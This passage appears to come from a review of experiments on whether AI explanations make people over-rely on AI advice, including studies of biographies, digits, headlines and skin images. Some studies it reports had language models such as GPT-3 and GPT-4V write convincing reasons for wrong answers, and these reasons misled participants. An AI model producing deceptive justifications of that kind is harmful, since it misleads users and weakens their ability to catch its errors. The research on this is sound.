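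The 320 participants, recruited through Prolific, made 20 decisions each and learned after each one whether they had been right. A quarter of them saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive depending on their group. The three versions were similar in length and reading level, and the words appeared one after another, as they do in a chatbot. The researchers expected, and registered in advance, that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately.

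Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when it gave explanations, most clearly when the explanations were neutral. The effect was weaker for somewhat persuasive explanations and could be due to chance, and reliance tapered off for extremely persuasive ones. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw explanations followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

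This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Khanna and colleagues' persuasiveness model, in which a more convincing explanation should always influence people more. One possible reason is that exaggerated language makes an argument seem worse. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative wording, and participants who read them took much longer to respond after the text had finished appearing, possibly because they were hesitating over it. The result also fits the shortcut account, in which the presence of reasons matters more than their strength, but the experiment didn't include empty explanations to test this.

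Marusich and colleagues found no difference in accuracy, which rules out a large improvement from explanations but not a small one from people agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right. If explanations made people accept five more in every hundred right predictions and five more in every hundred wrong ones, their accuracy would rise by only two points with an AI that is right 70% of the time. Luck alone makes a person's score over 20 decisions vary by about ten points, so an experiment with 80 people per version would probably not detect a gain that small.

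About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, as were 31% of those who saw neutral explanations. The figures were 23% and 24% for the two persuasive versions. The difference could be due to chance, but people have to reject some of the AI's mistakes to be more accurate than it, and the persuasive explanations did not help them do so.

### Easy and difficult decisions

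If people can recognise a bad reason only when they already have some idea of the right answer, explanations should work best on easy cases. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested this in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They had 200 people read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's prediction above the text, and 97 also saw coloured highlights on the words that had counted most for and against the prediction, as calculated by LIME.

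The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular profession for a biography, its difficulty is:

1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

With five professions to choose from, the most popular answer must have at least a fifth of the votes, so the formula gives 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes are evenly spread. The team chose 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly and that volunteers in a preliminary study had mostly classified differently from the AI. The difficulty of these biographies ranged from 0.1, where 92% of people gave the same answer, to 0.66, where 47% did. Each participant judged nine of these biographies without help and the other five with the AI's wrong prediction, mixed in with 14 biographies on which the AI was right.

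Both groups accepted the wrong prediction more often as the biographies became more difficult. On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted it less often than people who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and the researchers estimate that it reversed at a difficulty of about 0.5, where about 60% of unaided readers agree on an answer.

An example suggests why this might happen. Suppose the AI labels a psychologist's biography "physician" and highlights the word "patients". A reader who is already fairly sure that the person is a psychologist can see that the AI relied on a word that fits both professions, but an undecided reader takes the same highlight as a reason to choose "physician".

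The evidence for the benefit on easy decisions is stronger than the evidence for the harm on difficult ones. The effect changed with difficulty, but this change was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.039), and few of the biographies were at the difficult end. When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared each group of participants with unaided readers, the differences between people with and without highlights were no longer significant. On the most difficult biographies, people with and without highlights were about equally accurate. With five possible answers, someone who rejects a wrong prediction may still choose another wrong profession, so some of the extra agreement may have replaced one mistake with another.

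The highlights did not remove over-reliance even on easy biographies, where people chose the AI's wrong answer more often than unaided readers did, with or without highlights. Participants also seemed largely unaware of this influence. When 91 of them later rated how much they had thought about the AI's wrong predictions, their ratings did not vary significantly with the biography's difficulty or with whether they had seen highlights.

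Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when mazes were harder, which seems to contradict this, but mazes and biographies are difficult in different ways. A harder maze takes longer to solve, yet a suggested route through it is still easy to check. A difficult biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but more than one answer is plausible, and highlighting words doesn't show which is right.

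Explanations may therefore do more good when they direct people to something they can check. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports one of the clearest results in their favour. Specialists did tasks from real work with either a black-box AI or one that added a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which areas of an image influenced the answer. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps. A specialist can look at the marked area and judge whether there is a fault. However, a heatmap is only a borderline case of a logical explanation, and the lower error rate doesn't establish that people rejected more of the AI's mistakes. They may mainly have accepted more of its correct answers.

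*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) notes that more transparent automation can help people use its advice more accurately while also making them more inclined to agree with it. These effects are separate, so someone can become better at telling good advice from bad while needing less convincing to accept either. An explanation that is easy to check may improve people's judgment enough to make up for their greater readiness to agree.

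### Whether the experiments themselves breed complacency

Crowdworkers have little reason to think hard about a stranger's biography or the price of a used car. Zhang and colleagues paid £2 plus one penny for each correct answer. Marusich and colleagues paid $5 for a session that most people finished within 20 minutes. Many experiments also involve 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row, which few jobs would require. Bored participants may start accepting whatever the AI suggests, and researchers may mistake this for a general human tendency to over-trust AI.

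Some of the same researchers tested whether long sessions cause over-reliance. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues gave 47 people 50 biographies to classify, with or without highlighted words. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Every set of five contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track over-reliance throughout the series.

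As the objection predicts, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each set, or 13 points from the first set to the last, and people spent less and less time on each biography. But splitting the work into short sessions did not clearly help. Among people who worked in short sessions, over-reliance still rose for those who saw highlights and fell slightly for those who did not. If boredom were the whole explanation, the highlights should have done less harm to people who had regular breaks. With only about a dozen participants in each of the four groups, this pattern could easily be due to chance. The short sessions may also not have been very restful, because participants complained about how many there were. People may also come to trust an AI more as they get used to it, however long each session lasts.

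Task length cannot be the only cause, because Matschak and colleagues' participants judged only twelve cars and spent more than a minute on each, yet they still changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

Participants' motivation may matter more than length. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it had specialists do tasks that resembled their own work. Most of the nine that found it used crowdworkers with no stake in the outcome or gave specialists tasks unrelated to their jobs, such as having medical students label articles by topic. Three of the nine had specialists do realistic work, and according to Ziadeh and Knoche, these found much weaker evidence of the bias.

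The count is rough because the list of nine includes one study twice, and the survey's groups add up to ten. The studies also differed in their tasks as well as their participants. Most of those that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, for example whether a defendant would reoffend, which is harder than judging something that has already happened. Comparing the studies therefore cannot separate the effect of having a stake in the decision from the effect of an easier task.

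Radiologists reading mammograms also follow wrong AI scores. It is unclear whether giving people more responsibility would solve the problem. Automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. But in an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, 93 people selected job candidates with the help of an AI, and stressing their responsibility for the decision did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked its recommendations. Warning them that the AI could be wrong did make them check more.

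Complacency also explains the overall level of over-reliance better than it explains the difference that explanations make. Crowdworkers who see explanations have the same low pay and long series of cases as those who don't. If boredom made them all accept wrong advice equally, it would raise over-reliance in both groups and leave the gap between them unchanged. Complacency can explain the gap only if bored people react differently to explanations, perhaps by taking a paragraph of text as a sign of competence without reading it. That is plausible, and it would mean that attentive users might benefit from explanations that mislead crowdworkers. It would also mean that the experiments are a fair guide to people who use a chatbot in a hurry.

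### Reviews and meta-analyses

Reviews of the field mostly find little or no benefit from explanations, though they do not all address the same question. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. They found more promise in getting users to actively check the advice.

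The review's selection criteria may have affected this conclusion. It included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, which are more likely to report it than studies of decision-making in general. It also excluded conference papers, a major outlet for computer scientists, including Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Even so, three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Participants in these studies, who included police officers and mental health practitioners, tended to accept advice that matched what they already thought and to resist advice that did not.

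*Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which combined the numerical results of many experiments, as finding that people performed better when they had an AI that gave explanations. Marusich and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that explanations often add nothing to AI predictions. Both descriptions can be true, because people who see a prediction with an explanation can do better than people with no AI but no better than people who see the prediction alone. Only the comparison with the prediction alone measures what the explanation contributes.

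Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed a larger set of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by 0.23. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result. They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and machines divide the work.

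When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results on biographies, where highlights helped people reject wrong predictions when they were likely to know the answer already.

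Vaccaro and colleagues measured overall performance, not over-reliance, so their average would show no effect if gains and losses cancelled out, as they did for Bansal and colleagues. They also compared experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and these may have differed in many other ways. Nearly all of their evidence predates the widespread use of chatbots that explain their answers in fluent prose.

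A newer paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed all 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection and reached a more hopeful conclusion. It found that most experiments gave participants little chance to learn when they could trust the AI. When participants saw explanations and also found out whether their decisions were right, people and AI together tended to outperform either alone. When participants saw explanations without this feedback, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. The paper proposes that feedback teaches people to use explanations to check the AI.

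Two of the experiments described above partly test this idea, and neither supports it. Alufaisan and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both told participants after every decision whether they had been right, but explanations still did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's prediction alone. Twenty or fifty decisions may be too few to learn from, particularly when an AI's reasons sound much the same whether it is right or wrong. Because everyone in both experiments received feedback, the results cannot show how people would have done without it. Finding out would require an experiment that randomly assigns both explanations and feedback.

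## Experiments on the logical form and validity of explanations

Most of the online experiments compared one type of explanation with no explanation, so they cannot show whether its logic mattered. If people trust an AI's reasons because they are logical, a complete argument should persuade them more than one with gaps, and an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow should persuade them less. When tested, complete arguments have not been consistently more persuasive, but invalid ones have sometimes been less persuasive.

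### Deduction, induction and abduction

*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) applies the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning to AI explanations. Each argument has a cause (the facts of the case), an effect (the result) and a rule that connects them, and the three kinds differ in which part the reasoner has to work out. Deduction starts from the cause and the rule and derives the effect. Induction starts from causes and their effects and infers the rule. Abduction starts from the effect and the rule and infers the most likely cause.

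One of their examples is an AI that reads a handwritten digit as a 7:

| Style | What the AI shows with its answer | What the user has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | The features that identify the digit and the rule that links them to a 7 | Only whether to trust the AI |
| Inductive | Similar handwritten digits that are 7s | The rule: what makes them all 7s |
| Abductive | A heatmap of the areas that counted most | The cause: which strokes in those areas make this digit a 7 |

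A deductive explanation might state that the digit has a flat stroke at the top with a slanting stroke running down from its right end, and that any digit with those strokes is a 7. If both statements are true, the digit must be a 7, so the argument is valid. In the other two styles, the conclusion can be false even if everything in the explanation is true. For example, a digit may look like three examples of a 7 and still be a badly written 1. If people were persuaded by logical form, deductive explanations should therefore have the strongest effect.

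### Testing the three styles

Cau and colleagues tested the three styles with 659 people on handwritten digits and 665 on online reviews. Each person judged one item, either naming a digit or rating a review as good, average or bad. Everyone saw the AI's answer, and about three-quarters also saw an explanation in one of the styles. For digits, the explanation was three similar digits (inductive), a heatmap (abductive) or a written description (deductive). For reviews, it was three similar reviews, highlighted words, or a list of the most important words with their weights for and against each verdict.

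The researchers chose items so that the AI was right on half of them and had high certainty on half of them. They measured certainty by running the model many times on the same item with random parts switched off and checking how much its answers varied. Participants did not see this measure and were poor at guessing it. When the AI's certainty about a digit was low, about 78% of those who saw an explanation thought the AI was very confident, so the explanations did little to reveal its uncertainty.

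The paper reports its results as differences in log-odds. The odds of agreeing with the AI are the chance that a person agrees divided by the chance that they don't. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of this difference gives an odds ratio, which is one group's odds divided by the other's. On digits where the AI was certain, similar examples raised the log-odds of agreement by 1.342 compared with no explanation, which is an odds ratio of about 3.8. If half of the people without an explanation agreed with the AI, this ratio would mean that about 79% of those with examples agreed.

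The table shows the odds of agreeing with the AI relative to the odds for people who saw no explanation. A figure above 1 means more agreement, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Explanation | Digits, AI certain | Digits, AI unsure | Reviews, AI certain | Reviews, AI unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples (inductive) | 3.8* | 3.7* | 1.1 | 2.8* |
| Heatmap or highlights (abductive) | 0.29* | 5.3* | 0.41* | 5.1* |
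| Features and rule (deductive) | 0.98 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 2.7* |

Deductive explanations were never the most persuasive. On the digit task, they did not significantly affect people's agreement with the AI, while examples increased it whether or not the AI was certain. This counts against the idea that people trust explanations more when their form is more logical.

Examples also led to worse decisions. When the AI was certain about a digit, seeing examples cut the odds of a correct decision to about 0.22 times the odds without an explanation. The odds fell most when the AI was certain but wrong, to about 0.12 times. At that ratio, if half of the people without an explanation got a digit right, about 11% of those who saw examples would.

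Deductive explanations cut the odds of a correct decision to about 0.31 on digits where the AI was certain, but hardly changed how often people agreed with it. People may have accepted more of the AI's wrong answers and fewer of its right ones, or they may have rejected a wrong answer and then chosen another wrong digit.

The researchers suggest that examples persuade because the system picks them from the class it has predicted, choosing items similar to the one in question. If the system misreads a 4 as a 9, it shows the 9s that look most like that 4. The user sees a real resemblance but doesn't see the 4s that might look even more like the digit.

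These comparisons have a serious weakness, because each style came with its own set of digits. The AI was certain about only four digits in each set, and it had misread two of those. People without explanations saw digits from all three sets. A particularly misleading 4 in the set shown with examples could therefore account for part of the effect. The deductive explanations may also have been at a disadvantage because they described a picture in words, while the other styles used pictures.

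On reviews, none of the three styles significantly changed how often people were right. All three raised agreement when the AI was unsure, but when it was certain, only the highlighted words had an effect, and they lowered agreement. Participants were also worse at telling good advice from bad on reviews than on digits. The odds of agreeing with the AI on digits were about 15 times as high when it was right as when it was wrong, while on reviews there was practically no difference. People may not have realised how difficult the reviews were. Of the 284 participants who were confident about a review that a preliminary study had marked as hard, 211 were wrong.

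Strangely, heatmaps and highlighted words made people agree with the AI less when its confidence was high and more when it was low, the opposite of what a designer would want. This happened with both digits and reviews, so a few unusual digits are unlikely to be the only cause. Cau and colleagues have no explanation for it.

### Other comparisons of rules and examples

An earlier experiment found that examples helped people resist wrong advice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. Sixty-five participants saw inductive explanations in one half of the session and deductive explanations in the other. An inductive explanation showed four photographs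 of similar plates, and a deductive one listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with lists. Because the question had only two possible answers, everyone who answered incorrectly had accepted the AI's mistake, so over-reliance was 37% with photographs and 52% with lists. When the AI was right, participants accepted its answer 78% of the time with photographs and 81% with lists, a difference that could be due to chance. Discrimination was therefore 41 percentage points with photographs and 29 with lists.

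The photographs may have worked better than Cau and colleagues' examples because they could expose the AI's mistakes. The AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a user who sees a plate of churros next to four photographs of fries can tell that something is wrong. Cau and colleagues' examples looked like the misread digit, so they did not reveal the error.

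Participants nevertheless trusted the AI more when it gave lists (3.68 out of 5) than when it gave photographs (3.44). Buçinca and colleagues suspect that lists took more effort to evaluate, so people followed the recommendation without making that effort. They add that an explanation that seems to need more thought may also make the AI look more competent. The first possibility fits the cost-benefit account, and the second fits the authority account.

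A separate experiment with 183 people supports the idea that effort matters. These participants had to predict the AI's decision from its explanation, so they could not ignore the explanation. They trusted the AI more when it showed photographs (3.55 against 3.40), whereas people making their own decisions had the opposite preference.

The two research teams also use the word "deductive" differently. In Cau and colleagues' scheme, a deductive explanation includes the rule. Buçinca and colleagues' lists gave the ingredients but not how much fat each one contains, so users had to supply that themselves. One participant, thinking aloud about a cake, reasoned that nuts and dairy are both high in fat. The lists' poor results may reflect this extra work more than any effect of deduction.

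*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested explicit rules as explanations in an experiment on insulin doses. Forty-five people without diabetes imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual. A system gave each person advice with a rule, with examples or with no explanation. A rule might state that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 °C and would have advised a normal dose above 30 °C. The examples described a similar day on which the same advice had proved correct and a dissimilar day on which other advice had proved correct.

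Participants first made 18 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right. The advice was wrong in six of these cases, so they could find out when not to trust it. In the next 30 decisions, people given either rules or examples as explanations followed the advice more often than people given no explanation, but they were not significantly more accurate. Examples seemed somewhat more persuasive than rules, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

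With about 15 people in each group, these results are fragile. The effect of rules was barely significant (p = 0.049) after the researchers excluded a participant who followed the advice only a third of the time. The lack of a significant effect on accuracy doesn't rule out a moderate one.

The wrong advice came from wrong thresholds. The correct rules called for a higher dose above 26 °C, but the system used a threshold of 31 °C, so on a 28 °C day it would miss a reason to raise the dose. A rule-based explanation revealed the system's threshold, so someone who had learned the correct one could have spotted the error, but few people may have learned it that precisely. In a companion experiment with 45 other people, rule-based explanations helped participants name the factor behind a piece of advice, but did not significantly improve their predictions of what the system would advise in new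 situations.

The rule was a faithful explanation, and the advice followed from it, but the rule was false. People can be misled by such an explanation without making any mistake in logic.

### Valid and invalid reasons

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied how people respond to reasons for false claims, and whether it matters if the reasons are valid. The 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labelled the headline true or false, and the participant could change the rating. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw reasons for it. Everyone received both correct and incorrect labels.

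The reasons came from GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model. The researchers gave it a headline and had it complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because", whether or not the statement was correct. They then selected the explanations that were closest to the headline and least repetitive, so participants saw some of the model's better explanations.

These are the average ratings after the AI's feedback, worked out from the researchers' statistical model:

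| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right label only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right label with reasons | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with reasons | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Reasons made wrong labels more persuasive, moving ratings a further quarter of a point in the wrong direction for both true and false headlines. They made correct labels only slightly more persuasive, by 0.07 and 0.15 points. The label alone had a much larger effect, with ratings differing between wrong and correct labels by about 0.7 points for false headlines and a full point for true ones.

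Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones. Part of this difference may come from people's initial ratings. Honest feedback often agrees with what someone already thinks, and a person who first rated a headline 1.5 has little room to lower the rating further.

Adding reasons to the labels made no significant difference for a second set of statements, trivia items rated by 610 people. Wrong labels without reasons already moved ratings by 1.2 to 1.4 points compared with right ones. People may have had so little idea of the answers that they accepted the label without needing an argument.

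The researchers also measured how much participants trusted the AI. Among people who saw only labels, those who trusted the AI more were more influenced by wrong labels. But trust did not significantly change how much the reasons added to this influence. If reasons worked mainly by drawing on the AI's authority, they should have added more for people who trusted it. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so their experience of the AI's advice may have affected the ratings.

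To study validity, the researchers broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion and checked whether the conclusion followed. In an invented example from their paper, a headline claims that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis, and an AI supports this claim by asserting that two steps in making vaccines emit carbon monoxide. The argument is invalid because the premise could be true without vaccine production being the leading cause.

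When the AI labelled false headlines as true, invalid reasons were less persuasive than valid ones. The average rating was about 2.58 with valid reasons and 2.35 with invalid ones. A wrong label without any reasons averaged 2.39, so invalid reasons seem to have added nothing to the label's effect. Validity made no significant difference when the AI argued against true headlines, or for or against trivia items.

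This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that readers respond to an explanation's content, which is an assumption of Khanna and colleagues' persuasiveness model. The set contained only 28 headlines, and each had just one explanation supporting the wrong label, so the valid and invalid arguments were about different headlines, which may also have differed in how believable they were.

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, but this would not protect them from a valid argument with a false premise. Suppose the AI in the vaccine scenario instead claimed that making vaccines releases more greenhouse gas than any other human activity, and that the activity which releases the most is the leading cause of the climate crisis. It would then follow that making vaccines is the leading cause of the climate crisis. Checking the logic would reveal no error,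 so readers would need to know something about emissions to reject the argument.

A valid argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false premise, because true premises would make the conclusion true. Every valid argument for a wrong label in the experiment therefore had a false premise, and for false headlines, people found these arguments more convincing. The rice derivation also combines correct steps with a wrong assumption about the board.

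A language model can also easily make an invalid argument valid by adding a one-sentence premise that links the reasons to the conclusion. People who learned to treat validity as a sign of truth might become more willing to accept arguments changed in this way. Training in logic would help most if it also taught people to list the premises and check each one against another source.

### Errors planted in a chain of thought

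People are better at noticing some faults in an argument than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in chain-of-thought explanations and asked 800 people to look for them. Participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

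The researchers checked explanations for errors, then altered some of them in one of three ways. For an omission, they removed an important step and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with another part of the reasoning. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the explanations that had no planted error. Missing steps hardly affected participants' opinion of the AI. Participants' average agreement with the verdict was 4.00 when a step was missing and 4.21 when the reasoning was intact.

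An argument with a missing premise is strictly invalid, but people often leave out obvious steps and expect others to fill them in. Park and colleagues suggest that participants filled in the missing step, assuming it was too obvious to mention. An omission may also be harder to notice than a contradiction or an invented detail, because those appear in the text. This may also explain why invalidity had such limited effects in Danry and colleagues' experiment.

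Six AI models given the same task had the same difficulty, detecting 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. When the researchers told a model to look specifically for omissions, it found 90% of them but also reported errors in half of the error-free explanations. A second AI therefore cannot reliably check whether an argument is complete.

Whether people reported an error also depended on the verdict. The situations came from a collection in which human annotators had labelled each behaviour acceptable or unacceptable, and the AI's verdict matched this label in half of the cases. Participants agreed much more with the matching verdicts. These are the shares who reported an error:

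| Reasoning | Verdict matches the label | Verdict contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people often overlook flawed reasoning when they agree with the outcome. The figures for explanations without errors suggest, more precisely, that people were more willing to call the reasoning wrong when the verdict contradicted the label. In those cases they reported more errors of every kind, including errors that did not exist. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 27, 51 and 47 points for the three kinds of error when the verdict matched the label, and 21, 55 and 51 points when it did not. Participants were therefore about equally good at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning in both situations.

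Participants who missed a planted error trusted the AI almost as much as people whose explanation had no error (3.12 against 3.23). Those who reported an error trusted it much less (1.99). Finding the error may have lowered their trust, or some may have distrusted the AI first and reported an error for that reason.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations by adding confident words such as "clearly" and "definitely" or hedges such as "might" and "perhaps". Participants reported an error in 50% of the hedged explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. Tone did not significantly change their agreement or trust. Marusich and colleagues likewise found that forceful wording did not make people follow an AI more than neutral wording did. Park and colleagues' percentages include explanations without planted errors, so some of the drop in error reports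 could be due to fewer false alarms.

Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the reasoning made people agree more than a verdict alone would have. Asking participants directly about errors probably also made them more careful than usual, so ordinary chatbot users may miss more errors. An explanation without these errors can still be unfaithful, and readers cannot detect that from the text alone.

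### Empty explanations

If the mere presence of a reason persuades people, then even a reason with no content, which psychologists call a placebic reason, should work. In 1978, Ellen Langer and two colleagues reported an experiment in which a researcher asked people at a university photocopier to let them go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 93% if given the placebic reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% if told the researcher was in a rush.

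The empty reason stopped working when the favour was larger. When the researcher had twenty pages to copy, 24% of people agreed whether they were given no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when given the real reason. Langer concluded that people respond automatically to the form of a request when little is at stake, and pay attention to its content when agreeing would inconvenience them. This fits the cost-benefit account and suggests that empty explanations should have more effect on crowdworkers than on people making important decisions.

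In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea with an AI system that recommended meals. Thirty people received recommendations with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. Participants reported similar levels of trust with empty and real explanations. However, with about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured trust by questionnaire and did not measure whether people relied on the recommendations.

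Work by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues from the same year points in the opposite direction. They showed people an image classifier that highlighted the parts of each picture it had supposedly used. When the highlights made no sense to a human, participants underestimated the system's accuracy. A meaningless highlight gives people a visible reason to doubt the system, whereas an empty sentence such as "the algorithm selected this meal" gives them nothing to object to. The result conflicts with Khanna and colleagues' model, in which even the worst explanation cannot lower trust.

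Neither Danry and colleagues' invalid arguments nor Cau and colleagues' heatmaps consistently made people more likely to believe the AI, which also makes it unlikely that simply giving an explanation is enough.

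## Experiments on medical decisions by lay people, students and doctors

Knowing a subject might protect people from a well-argued wrong answer, because they should be able to test the argument against what they know. Medicine is a good test of this because diagnoses have right answers and researchers can recruit both beginners and specialists. Three large experiments gave conflicting results. Written reasons misled lay people and medical students, seemed to do little harm to primary care physicians, and accompanied better diagnoses among radiologists.

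### Lay people judging skin images

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia University's DBMI. Participants studied a short tutorial on warning signs, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, then judged twelve photographs. An image-recognition model gave advice on each one. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was always right on ten and wrong on two.

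Some participants saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, three similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a few lines of written reasons. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the reasons but had no part in the diagnosis. The researchers gave it the photograph and the image model's prediction, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that prediction to a lay person. The written reasons therefore supported the prediction without showing how the image model had reached it.

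These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, between people's unaided answers and their answers after seeing the advice:

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

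When the AI was wrong, its prediction alone caused most of the loss in accuracy. Adding written reasons increased that loss by 6.5 points, and increased the gain when the AI was right by 4.8 points. Because there were only two possible answers, the losses directly measure a rise in over-reliance.

Neither of those two differences is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.18 when the AI was right and p = 0.11 when it was wrong), but the gap between the gain and the loss was significantly wider with written reasons than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The experiment is therefore better evidence that reasons made lay people follow the AI more than of the exact size of either effect. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, and only about 78 people per version answered before seeing the advice.

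Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help, almost entirely because people mistook fewer harmless moles for melanomas. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11 percentage points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which could be due to chance.

In one case, the image model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by writing that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Someone who has just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, but not that some harmless moles are also asymmetrical, will see the asymmetry in the photograph and feel that they have checked the answer. Xu and colleagues report that the reasons rarely contained invented signs but often relied on features that were ambiguous or only partly present.

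Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained about 11 points more from written reasons than from heatmaps, and about 9 points more than from similar images. When the explanations were good, the differences were small. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users infer accuracy from the quality of an explanation, unless lay people judge quality differently from dermatologists, for example by how smoothly a text reads.

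Written reasons also made people's confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy when the AI was wrong. As a result, according to Columbia DBMI, doctors would likely have to diagnose patients and also talk them out of a diagnosis they already believe.

### Primary care physicians and a harder task

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a more difficult task: diagnosing a skin disease from a photograph, without any patient history. The physicians typed in up to three diagnoses. The AI chose from 34 conditions and was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI's help and about 33% with it.

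They improved most with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least with written reasons (17.7 points), although this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever version they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall". In Columbia DBMI's article, Xu explains that experts check an explanation against what they know, whereas less experienced users can come to treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

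The physicians' results support this only weakly, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate. If they were equally accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong, their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points, about half as much as the lay people's did. Only about 19 physicians per version answered before seeing the advice, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, so each group would have had only five or six right answers that wrong advice could change. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces a wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, even though that physician has accepted wrong advice.

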